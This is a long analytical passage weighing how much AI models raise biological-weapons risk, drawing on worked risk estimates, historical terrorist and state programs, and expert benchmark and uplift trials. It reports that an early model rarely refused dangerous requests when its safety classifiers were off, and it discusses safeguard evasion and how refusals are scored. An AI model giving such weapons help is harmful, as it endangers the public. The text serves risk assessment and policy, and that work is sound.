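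Amodei was still optimistic about cyber risks in May 2026, after Anthropic had judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release widely. Fortune (2026) reported that he called the risks "very real" but argued that a good response could leave things better than before. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio, an organization that works on preventing pandemics, says that dangerous ability is harder to observe and measure in biology than in cybersecurity, where the warning signs were relatively clear. Defenders of computer systems can also learn from frequent small attacks, while in biology the first clear warning might be a disaster.

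### A worked example with invented numbers

Whether a very rare motive is enough depends on how rare it is, which can be illustrated with invented figures. If a billion people use capable models without safeguards, and one in ten million of them wants to cause mass death with a biological agent, then 100 people have that motive. If 1% of them persist with an attempt in a given year, there is one attempt a year. If 1% of attempts succeed, there is one success a century on average.

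If better models triple the success rate to 3%, the expected number of successes also triples, to 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years. If the success rate stays at 1% but only a tenth as many people persist, the expected number falls to 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years.

| Invented case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
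|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | about 10% |
| Success rate tripled | 1 | 3% | 0.03 | about 26% |
| Persistence cut tenfold | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 | about 1% |
| Both changes | 0.1 | 3% | 0.003 | about 3% |

In the last case, models have made every attacker three times as likely to succeed, and the danger is still less than a third of what it was at the start. An error of a factor of ten in the guess about persistence matters more than a tripling of ability. But the starting figures also show why Amodei worries about such rare people. If one success killed a million people, a rate of 0.01 a year would mean 10,000 expected deaths annually, from a population in which 9,999,999 of every ten million users would never consider it. (Nearly every actual year would have no deaths at all, which makes the risk easy to dismiss.)

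Righetti did the same kind of calculation with estimates based on past cases, surveys and interviews. He estimated that about 89,000 people worldwide could make and release a virus without being stopped, and that there is a 0.15% chance each year that at least one of them causes an epidemic. He then imagined a future model, with no further safeguards, that helps with planning and raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus from 1% to 11%. The number of capable people would rise about elevenfold, to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, to roughly 1%. The risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because most of the additional people belong to groups he considers less likely to try.

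His range for that second figure runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. The low end equals his central estimate for a world without such a model, so even this careful attempt leaves it uncertain how much danger AI would add. He also assumes the imagined model's ability rather than basing it on test results.

### Objections about what models add

When Anthropic began warning about biological misuse in 2023, skeptics replied that all the necessary information was already on Google. Amodei answers that this was never true, because Google lacks some key steps and much practical know-how. He says that by the end of 2023, models were already providing information on some steps that Google could not. Anthropic also points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, which a novice would struggle to sort.

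Even information that is easy to find can be dangerous to spread, depending on who the likely attackers are. Lewis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that publishing it adds little risk if the attackers are few and sophisticated, since they probably know it already or will soon discover it, but can be risky if they are numerous and unskilled, since many of them would never have found it. The argument about AI concerns these unskilled attackers. The skeptics' objection is about uplift, however, and Anthropic's planning trial is evidence against it only for written plans.

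Skeptics then argued that models could not help from start to finish. Amodei replied by citing Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements and comparing the help he fears to technical support, with a model helping an ordinary person fix problems as they arise over weeks or months. His reply describes what a sufficiently good model could do, but doesn't show that current models do it.

AI help with only part of the process could still change who is likely to carry out an attack. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a chain of steps that an actor must complete, with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. In the model, a powerful actor is the likely source of any attack that occurs, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

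Suppose an attack requires every step to succeed, and that one strong actor has a 90% chance at each step while 100 weak actors each have a 50% chance. With ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about 35% of the time, and the weak actors together produce about 0.1 successes on average. With three steps, the strong actor's chance rises to 73%, but the weak actors' average rises to 12.5 successes. A model that reliably handled seven of the ten steps would have this effect even if it couldn't help with the other three. But if one of those three were nearly impossible for a beginner, the weak actors would still rarely succeed.

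Other people point to controls that don't involve AI, such as synthesis screening. Amodei calls screening a complement to safeguards on models, not a substitute. The objection is stronger than his reply suggests. In the worked example, a control that stopped nine in ten attempts, whether or not the attacker used AI, would more than cancel a tripling of the success rate. This is a good argument for spending money and effort on such controls, but it doesn't show that the danger is small while they are incomplete.

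### Whether anyone would try

Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use a model this way may rarely want to. Most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and few have the patience for a process that takes months. A contagious agent could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. He also observes that murderers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any change in technology to explain the shift.

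He writes that he has rarely seen anyone raise this objection, but biosecurity specialists have debated it for years. Righetti found that almost all the experts he interviewed considered the motive exceptionally rare, though several still thought attempts plausible as "once-in-a-generation" events. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, and they usually prefer simpler methods. COVID-19 showed the world what a pandemic can do, but it does not seem to have led ISIS or al-Qaeda to give biological weapons more thought.

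In reply, Amodei says that motives can change for any reason, and that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers will put great time and effort into a plan. He adds that advances in biology might make attacks more selective and so more attractive to some people. He considers the lack of motive "very flimsy protection," because even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once."

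The September 11 hijackers are a good counterexample to the claim about patience. Al-Qaeda was skeptical of the plan at first because of its scale and complexity, but went ahead anyway. However, the remark that an attack only has to happen once describes how bad one would be, and gives no reason to expect one. The same remark applies to an event that comes once in ten thousand years, so whether society should worry this decade depends on how often such attacks are likely to happen.

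Nobody knows that rate, so Righetti estimated it in several ways. Past pursuit of chemical and biological weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. A comparison with plots to assassinate US presidents suggested 0.1 per million people. Estimates based on how many people hold extreme beliefs went as low as 0.00002, and some answers to a survey of experts and forecasters went as high as 100, but he treated both extremes as outer limits. His own estimate for science graduates is 0.03, with a hundredfold range from 0.003 to 0.3. He thinks further research will probably reduce this uncertainty less than the others in his model, although governments with secret intelligence may do better. Public records can miss many cases. For one well-known poison, some experts believed that the number of people in the United States who intend to use it each year was more than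 30 times what official figures implied.

The invented example used a lower rate of attempts than any of Righetti's main estimates. One attempt a year among a billion people is 0.001 per million, a tenth of the rate he gave to people without a science degree. The example also assumed that motive stays fixed as ability rises, which he doubts. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success will probably give up, but they might go ahead if a model cut the work to three months and raised the chance to 20%. If better models tripled both persistence and the chance of success, the expected number of successes in the example would rise ninefold, to 0.09 a year.

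Other critics accept the danger but think the argument focuses on the wrong attackers. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher. They write that the field is "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and organized groups. Amodei concentrates on small actors because they are the most numerous and can do great harm wherever destruction is much easier than defense. But an organized group can supply the necessary patience. In the invented example, a single group certain to make one attempt a year would add as many attempts as all 100 loners together, and its attempts would probably be better.

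## What past attempts at biological and nuclear terrorism show

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had the patience, money and motive that most lone attackers lack, but its biological weapons hurt nobody. The cult grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Philipp Bleek traces its turn to mass violence to the 1990 parliamentary elections, when it spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse, and after the defeat he set out to hasten it.

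The head of the cult's biological program had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult first produced a liquid that it hoped contained botulinum toxin, a potent poison. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with key members, some on death row, puts the total at about 450 metric tons. Mice exposed to the liquid showed no ill effects, but the cult still sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police didn't notice.

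In 1993 the cult tried to spread anthrax, at first from the roof of its own building in a residential neighborhood. Neighbors complained about the smell, and the police took samples but didn't test them until after the cult's subway attack two years later. Again, no one was harmed. According to Bleek, Asahara decided that the Americans had deliberately exaggerated bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

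Aum had also been working on chemical weapons. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of terrorism offers. Both programs had the same leader, the same funds and the same need for secrecy, so erratic leadership can't be the whole reason the biological one failed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, blamed the difference on practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel," while a trained person making chemical weapons can "follow the recipe." (The comparison isn't perfect, since different people ran the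 two programs and the chemists may simply have been better.)

Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous organism, and that several later obstacles would probably have stopped it even if it had. But he blames much of the failure on bungling, and expects that a more careful group could get further.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to three media offices and two US senators, according to CIDRAP (2011), a news service on infectious disease. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department assigned 25 to 30 full-time investigators, who interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses on six continents. In 2010, the department formally concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

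No court tested that conclusion, because Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while the FBI was preparing charges. Scientific reviewers found genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and a flask at Ivins's institute but could not rule out other sources, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The reviewers had no mandate to judge anyone's guilt. Their chair told the Associated Press (2011) that the science was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated."

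If the FBI was right, one man with professional training and lawful access to a laboratory did what Aum could not do with a large organization and millions of dollars. That supports the view that skill matters more than money. He would also have gained little from a chatbot, since he already had the expertise it is supposed to supply. If the FBI was wrong, nobody knows how skilled the attacker was, and the case is much weaker evidence for either point.

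### Large state programs

Governments have had far more time and staff than Aum, but most of those that pursued biological weapons had little success. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus (2025) count only about two dozen countries that have organized biological weapons programs since the start of the 20th century. Most of these programs employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. The main exception was the Soviet program, which had tens of thousands of employees.

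Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that gathering the right information and experts isn't enough, because success also depends on how a program organizes and manages them. In a 2014 book of the same name, she gave these figures for some of the best-known efforts:

| Program | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | about 60 years | about $35 billion | Weapons using several known agents; work on engineered agents remained exploratory |
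| United States | 27 years | about $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs |
| Iraq | 20 years | over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | about $10 million | No casualties |

The Soviet Union spent fifty times as much as the United States and still did not get the new generation of weapons it wanted. But Richard Moulange, a biosecurity policy researcher, told the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that the Soviet program very likely produced large quantities of usable weapons, including smallpox, which is contagious. Soviet leaders intended them for a major war with the United States.

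Cross and Carus have another explanation for why so few countries have built biological weapons. They think governments mostly saw little military use for them, which made it easy to sign treaties banning them. Britain, France and the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence. If they are right, the small number of programs is better evidence of low demand than of how hard the weapons are to make.

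Armies also want weapons that work predictably and don't harm their own side. An apocalyptic cult may not care about either, so the drawbacks that discouraged governments might not discourage a group like Aum. Cross and Carus agree that, among non-state groups, only apocalyptic ones are likely to want a pandemic. They add that exhaustive searches have found no such groups today.

### Attempts to get nuclear weapons

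Asahara was obsessed with nuclear war, and Aum tried to buy a nuclear weapon before it thought of building one. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) describes how Aum repeatedly approached senior Russian officials and scientists. They refused to supply what the cult wanted, even though Aum had high-level contacts and Russian nuclear sites had a reputation for poor security. The cult then looked into mining uranium in Australia, where it bought land. Once its leaders understood how difficult it would be to build a bomb, they put their money into chemical weapons.

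Al-Qaeda's attempts to acquire a nuclear weapon also appear to have failed. In Sudan in the mid-1990s, it tried to buy nuclear material but fell for swindlers who offered it radiological waste and a fictitious substance called "red mercury." Later, under Taliban protection in Afghanistan, it consulted Pakistani nuclear scientists. Papers that investigators recovered in Kabul and elsewhere during and after the 2001 invasion suggest that it was very interested in nuclear weapons but had made little progress on designing or building one. It may also have tried to buy finished weapons from Russia and elsewhere.

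In the third case, two fuel rods vanished from a research reactor in Kinshasa in the late 1970s. Two decades later, an Italian smuggling ring tried to sell one of them to undercover police. By 2005 nobody had publicly explained what happened to the other. The rods held small amounts of low-enriched uranium, which would have been extremely difficult to use in a weapon, but the case shows that nuclear material can go missing despite international inspections.

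Both groups failed before they obtained any fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires. Terrorists can't make it themselves, because production takes large, specialized plants. In the 1970s and 1980s, intelligence agencies thought terrorists might well be able to build a crude bomb if they got enough of it. Nobody knows whether the agencies were right, because no group is known to have obtained enough. RAND also lists the technical difficulty of building a bomb among the reasons both groups failed, so lack of material was probably not their only problem.

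Aum got started much more easily in biology than in nuclear weapons. It had equipment, a production site and tons of product, but it couldn't make anything that worked. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says nuclear weapons have two barriers, material and expertise, while biological weapons have only one, expertise. An AI model can supply at least some expertise but no uranium. The historical record is therefore a reason to worry more about AI in biology, if the expertise past groups lacked is the kind a model can pass on.

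### Would a patient tutor have helped?

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that detailed instructions are mostly not enough to make a biological weapon, even for skilled people. Her best evidence comes from the Soviet program. A plant in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had already developed, but it still took five years to produce the weapon. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took a further three years of experiments.

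She told Hear This Idea that leading virologists at another Soviet institute needed five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American weapons scientists told her they had needed about two decades because they started from nothing. She also asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then had him go through the whole process. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and he concluded that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

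Some of the knowledge she means is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. Secrecy makes this knowledge harder to build up, because a covert program keeps its people apart and can't ask outsiders for help. She also writes in her book that fear of harsh punishment for failure led staff in the Soviet and Iraqi programs, and in Aum, to report false results.

But none of these people had anything like a modern AI model. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that PhD students now value having "an infinitely patient postdoc-level assistant" to turn to when an experiment goes wrong. He said AI could help today with some of the mistakes on the public record, including Aum's. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. They think models can put into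 words much of what makes a technical project succeed. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

That example is weaker than it looks because the bomber succeeded at chemistry, as Aum also did. The bomber, Anders Behring Breivik, had advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained anthrax or the means to produce it.

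Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to the argument about tutors that a beginner can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even perfect advice is only words. This is a good objection to the idea that a model could replace training, but it is less convincing against the idea that a model could shorten it. The Russian team that arrived in Kazakhstan included people who could demonstrate the work as well as people who could answer questions, and it is unclear from the history how much each contributed. A model could provide much of the benefit if most of it came from the answers, but far less if it came from the demonstrations.

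Aum's failure doesn't settle the question either. A competent adviser would probably have warned the cult that its first product was harmless, but the cult already had test results pointing that way and went ahead anyway. A model can't make a leader like Asahara listen to such a warning. On the other hand, a group that needed fewer specialists would have fewer of the problems of trust and secrecy that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. Members could also ask a model questions they wouldn't dare ask an outside expert, though the company running the model might be monitoring their conversations.

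### How much weight the record can bear

Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons: Aum's program and the 2001 letters. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate. Even if a group like Aum had a one-in-three chance of causing mass deaths, two such groups would both fail 44% of the time. Anthrax and botulinum toxin also don't normally spread from person to person, so the casualty figures are a poor guide to what a contagious agent could do.

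The long absence of attacks is better evidence. After Aum, several public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). Cross and Carus know of no use of biological weapons since the 2001 letters. People who make similar predictions about AI should take this record seriously. As with Joy's warning in 2000, it is harder to tell whether terrorists lacked interest or skill, and tighter security may also have helped prevent attacks.

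The public record is also incomplete. Aum's biological attacks went unrecognized for years because they failed, and Japanese investigators later concentrated on the chemical program because it had killed people. Other failed plots may still be unknown. Even with secret intelligence, the Allies in the Second World War overestimated Germany's biological program and seem to have had no idea how extensive Japan's was. US intelligence later grossly underestimated the Soviet program.

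Moulange cites Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott, a former RAND researcher, that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically, but outsiders can't check this claim. One of the better public sources is a University of Maryland database of attempts by non-state groups to use unconventional weapons. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) report in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that the US government stopped funding it in 2024. The team still collects data but can no longer afford to maintain the database. Arnold and Mauroni want policymakers to pay more attention to records like these and less to hypothetical AI-enabled attacks.

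Aum's biological program ended more than thirty years ago, and biology has changed a great deal since. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s, commentators have predicted that each new advance, including synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and gene editing, would put biological weapons within reach of untrained people. Her skepticism about these predictions has held up well so far, though none of those earlier tools could answer a beginner's questions, as AI models can.

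## Expert question tests and attack-planning exercises

Researchers have two main ways to test on paper whether AI models can give a beginner this kind of help. They compare a model's score on hard laboratory questions with scientists' scores, or they ask people to answer questions or plan an attack, some with a model and some without. Nobody handles an organism, so the tests are safe and fairly quick, and AI companies have relied on them when deciding which models need stronger safeguards.

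### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical knowledge of virology, especially the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 322 questions written and reviewed by PhD-level virologists. Each question sets out a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. To get credit, a model must pick every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about one time in 16 on a question with four statements and one time in a thousand on a question with ten. The test covers methods with both good and harmful uses but leaves out openly hazardous material.

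Thirty-six virologists also took the test and averaged 22.1%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. Their average was low partly because one wrong choice loses the whole question, and because they couldn't consult colleagues as they can at work. A model that beats them under these conditions gives better quick advice about a stranger's experiment, but it isn't necessarily a better virologist.

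Zhang and colleagues note that in 2025 the leading model, OpenAI's o3, outscored 94% of the virologists, or all but about two of them. The virologists answered questions in their own specialties, so breadth of knowledge alone doesn't explain the model's higher score. The signatories of the June 2026 letter on DNA screening were probably referring to this result when they wrote that AI systems outperform virologists in their own fields.

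Scores have kept rising. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which got 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done the same. In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) put OpenAI's latest flagship model at about 61%, close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio found no "distinct step change" in the new model's biological abilities. The model did slightly better than its predecessor on questions about human pathogens, and worse on molecular biology and very specialized knowledge.

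Older scores are hard to compare with these. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also ranks o3 first on a set of SecureBio's virology questions. But that set had 350 questions and an average human score of 40%, nearly twice the human average on the current version.

### Counting refusals

Newer models also refuse some of the questions, and testers have to decide how to score a refusal. They can count it as a wrong answer, count it as a right one, or leave the question out. SecureBio's 61% leaves refusals out. OpenAI published the other two figures for GPT-6 Astra, on the four tests it uses to judge whether a model could help novices:

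| Test | Questions | Expert mark | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (the VCT) | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The expert mark is roughly the score of an expert who did better than 80% of the others, except on the tacit-knowledge test, where it reflects a consensus of expert answers.

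OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the mark on three of the four. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, ten short of the mark, and it passes only if another 16 questions that it refused to answer fully count as successes. Counting them is a reasonable precaution, because the model may well be able to answer them. But a model that refused every question would score 100%, so the adjusted score can rise just because a company has trained its model to refuse more often. OpenAI thinks this explains most of the large jumps in Astra's scores.

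To test models on published procedures, OpenAI gives them common procedures with serious errors added, describes the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports a median score of 42% for nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Astra therefore performs like an average scientist on this test, which is odd because it beats every virologist on the VCT. Having to write answers instead of choosing them can't fully explain the weaker result, since Astra did well on the unpublished procedures, which also require written answers.

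OpenAI says that only people who have tried a procedure themselves know the answers to the troubleshooting questions in its tacit-knowledge test. A high score therefore suggests that a model has learned much of what experts know but rarely publish.

### Planning an attack with and without a model

A user still has to get the knowledge out of the model and use it. In one of the first tests of this, in 2023, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out that the exercise had no control group, so nobody knows how far the students would have got with a search engine.

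RAND added that comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Its 45 participants, who had varying knowledge of biology and language models, worked in teams. Researchers randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and scored the teams' attack plans. Teams with a model did not score significantly higher. The models were ordinary versions with their safeguards in place, and they refused some requests, so the trial partly measured how well the safeguards worked.

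OpenAI's trial, also published in 2024, was more than twice as large. It tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, some with GPT-4 and the internet and the rest with only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

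Many people took these results as reassuring. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk, because they offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. But a small trial will usually miss a real effect unless the effect is large. RAND's 45 people worked in teams, so they produced far fewer than 45 plans.

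The Claude Opus 4 trial, in which average scores rose from 25% to 63%, gave a very different result a year later. Anthropic contrasts it with an experiment of similar design from 2023, evidently RAND's, and attributes the difference to better models. Better models must explain much of the difference, but Anthropic also removed the model's safeguards, which RAND had not done, so some of it probably arose because the model refused fewer requests. Biodefense experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps and found substantially fewer critical failures in those that people wrote with Claude 4 models than in the control group's. Small samples were also a weakness in this kind of research. Zhang and colleagues criticize previous uplift trials for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

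AI also helps trained people. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a trial in which 33 biologists with PhDs planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with only the internet averaged 0.37 out of 1, while those who also had AI averaged 0.64, about 1.7 times as high. This time the difference was statistically significant. None of the plans was fully viable.

Such averages can mislead because a rubric gives credit for each step a planner gets right, while an attack needs every step to be right. A plan that scores 64% but has one fatal mistake will fail, as will a plan that scores 37%. The trials show that models improve plans a lot, but not how close anyone has come to a plan that would work.

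### Novices on expert questions

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, gave novices much harder questions and much more time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They recruited 57 people in two groups. Ten had backgrounds outside science, such as English or philosophy, and worked through written and multiple-choice questions for two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Each usually did one long computing task, with or without AI models.

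Control participants could search the web but were not allowed to use AI, including the AI summaries in search engines. The other participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answers against another's.

Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were right over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for the control group, or roughly three and a half times as often. Their odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 4.16 times the control group's, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The effect is big even at the bottom of that interval, although novices with models still got most answers wrong.

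On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the virologists' average of 22.2%. Novices with models also beat experts on questions about human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but experts scored higher in molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. The comparison with experts is less fair than the one with novices who had no models, because the experts had at most half an hour per question and no AI. A virologist with the same models and time as the novices would presumably have done better than both groups.

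The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices who were using models. Most participants (83%) tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense on a test where the models usually do better than the person taking it, but it is riskier in a laboratory, where one confident mistake can ruin weeks of work and no one checks the answer.

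The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic subjects, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants had found questions from this test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The result may therefore not support their suggestion that people add something on open-ended problems.

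Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the control group scored 58% and the group with models 53%. The researchers had handed every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, much of what models contribute elsewhere may be finding the right information and picking it out from the rest. (The task also had other problems, including a missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models.)

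Using AI models made participants more confident as well as more accurate. When participants with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. Since more than half of the answers they were certain of were wrong, people in either group would waste a lot of effort on a real project.

Zhang and colleagues' strongest conclusion was that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. They based this on participants' comments, which in 89.6% of cases gave no sign that people with models had difficulty getting past safeguards. The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a participant who doesn't complain about refusals may never have met one. At least one of the tests, the VCT, deliberately leaves out the most hazardous material, which is what safeguards are meant to block. The models also dated from mid-2025.

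A more basic limitation is the small number of participants. Ten people supplied the results for six of the eight sets of tasks, including the VCT, and some participants had earlier experience testing language models. The effect is probably too large to be an accident of who took part, but a different group might have shown a somewhat larger or smaller one.

### How companies acted on the results

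Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, its name for a set of stronger protections, including safety classifiers, that it had not used for any earlier model. Within a year, Claude had gone from below the experts' average on the VCT to comfortably above it, and the planning trials also suggested that it had become more capable. These results did not prove that Opus 4 could help someone with a basic scientific education build a weapon, but Anthropic applied the protections because it could no longer confidently rule this out.

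This approach shifts the burden of proof, because weak evidence of danger is enough to bring in safeguards if the evidence of safety is also weak. That seems right for a risk of this size, since unneeded safeguards would mostly waste money and frustrate some biologists. So outsiders shouldn't read the decision to add safeguards as a finding that the model was dangerous.

OpenAI made the same kind of decision two months later, when it rated ChatGPT Agent High in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated July 17, 2025. OpenAI acknowledged there that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help novices. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra High, again as a precaution, and added that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

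GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on November 17, 2026, has the same High rating for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's rating has therefore not changed in 16 months, while VCT scores have risen well above every expert's. A model can improve a great deal and still be rated High, because the level starts where a company can't rule out that a model would give a novice some help and ends only where a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat.

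Google DeepMind sets its Critical Capability Levels by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so if nobody took protective measures. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information among four areas where future models are most likely to pose severe risk. Google DeepMind last updated the framework in April 2026. Because each level covers a whole route to harm, a record score on a question test, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, doesn't by itself mean that a model has reached that level.

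### How far to trust tests on paper

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the early studies in December 2024 and concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. They found small samples, missing control groups and poorly reported methods. For example, Anthropic had announced "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without fully reporting how it had measured this. Several of the reviewers worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, and others came from universities and research institutes. One of the reviewers, Sayash Kapoor, later signed the letter on DNA screening.

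These criticisms were fair, but they weaken the evidence that models don't help as well as the evidence that they do. Peppin and colleagues wrote that the available evidence suggested no meaningful increase in risk, but that conclusion rested on the same small trials whose methods they had just called immature. The later trials answer part of the criticisms, since the Mythos Preview trial and Zhang's both had an internet-only comparison and found effects too large to attribute to chance.

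Companies also run most of these trials themselves, choose which scores count as worrying, and decide what to publish. Their outside help came from very few places. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four early studies that Peppin and colleagues tabulated, and it helped OpenAI build its tacit-knowledge test. A company could be tempted to favor a low result, which lets it release a model with fewer restrictions, or a high one, which makes the model look powerful.

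Outside testing helps with this. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before release and kept control of its own methods. It found that an early version rarely refused one kind of dangerous request when the separate safety classifiers were off, and OpenAI changed the model. That finding and the change that followed are better evidence of independence than any statement of principles. Still, SecureBio could test only what OpenAI let it see, and it had four days before it delivered preliminary findings. It also exists to prevent pandemics, so it is unlikely to understate the danger.

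Better reporting would let readers judge test results for themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for what companies should disclose about such tests and supplies sample passages. In one, a developer that can't compare its model with real experts asks eight independent specialists what different scores would mean. After three rounds of discussion, they agree that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. The numbers are illustrative, but following this example would make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result.

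A benchmark is saturated when models do so well that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for help to novices, those on tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures, because they may be saturated. They are two of the three tests on which Astra passed the expert mark. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method to estimate how difficult each task is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It found that many tasks no longer give researchers useful information, but the hard ones still do. Recent models have made most of their gains on hard tasks that experts believe matter for real risks.

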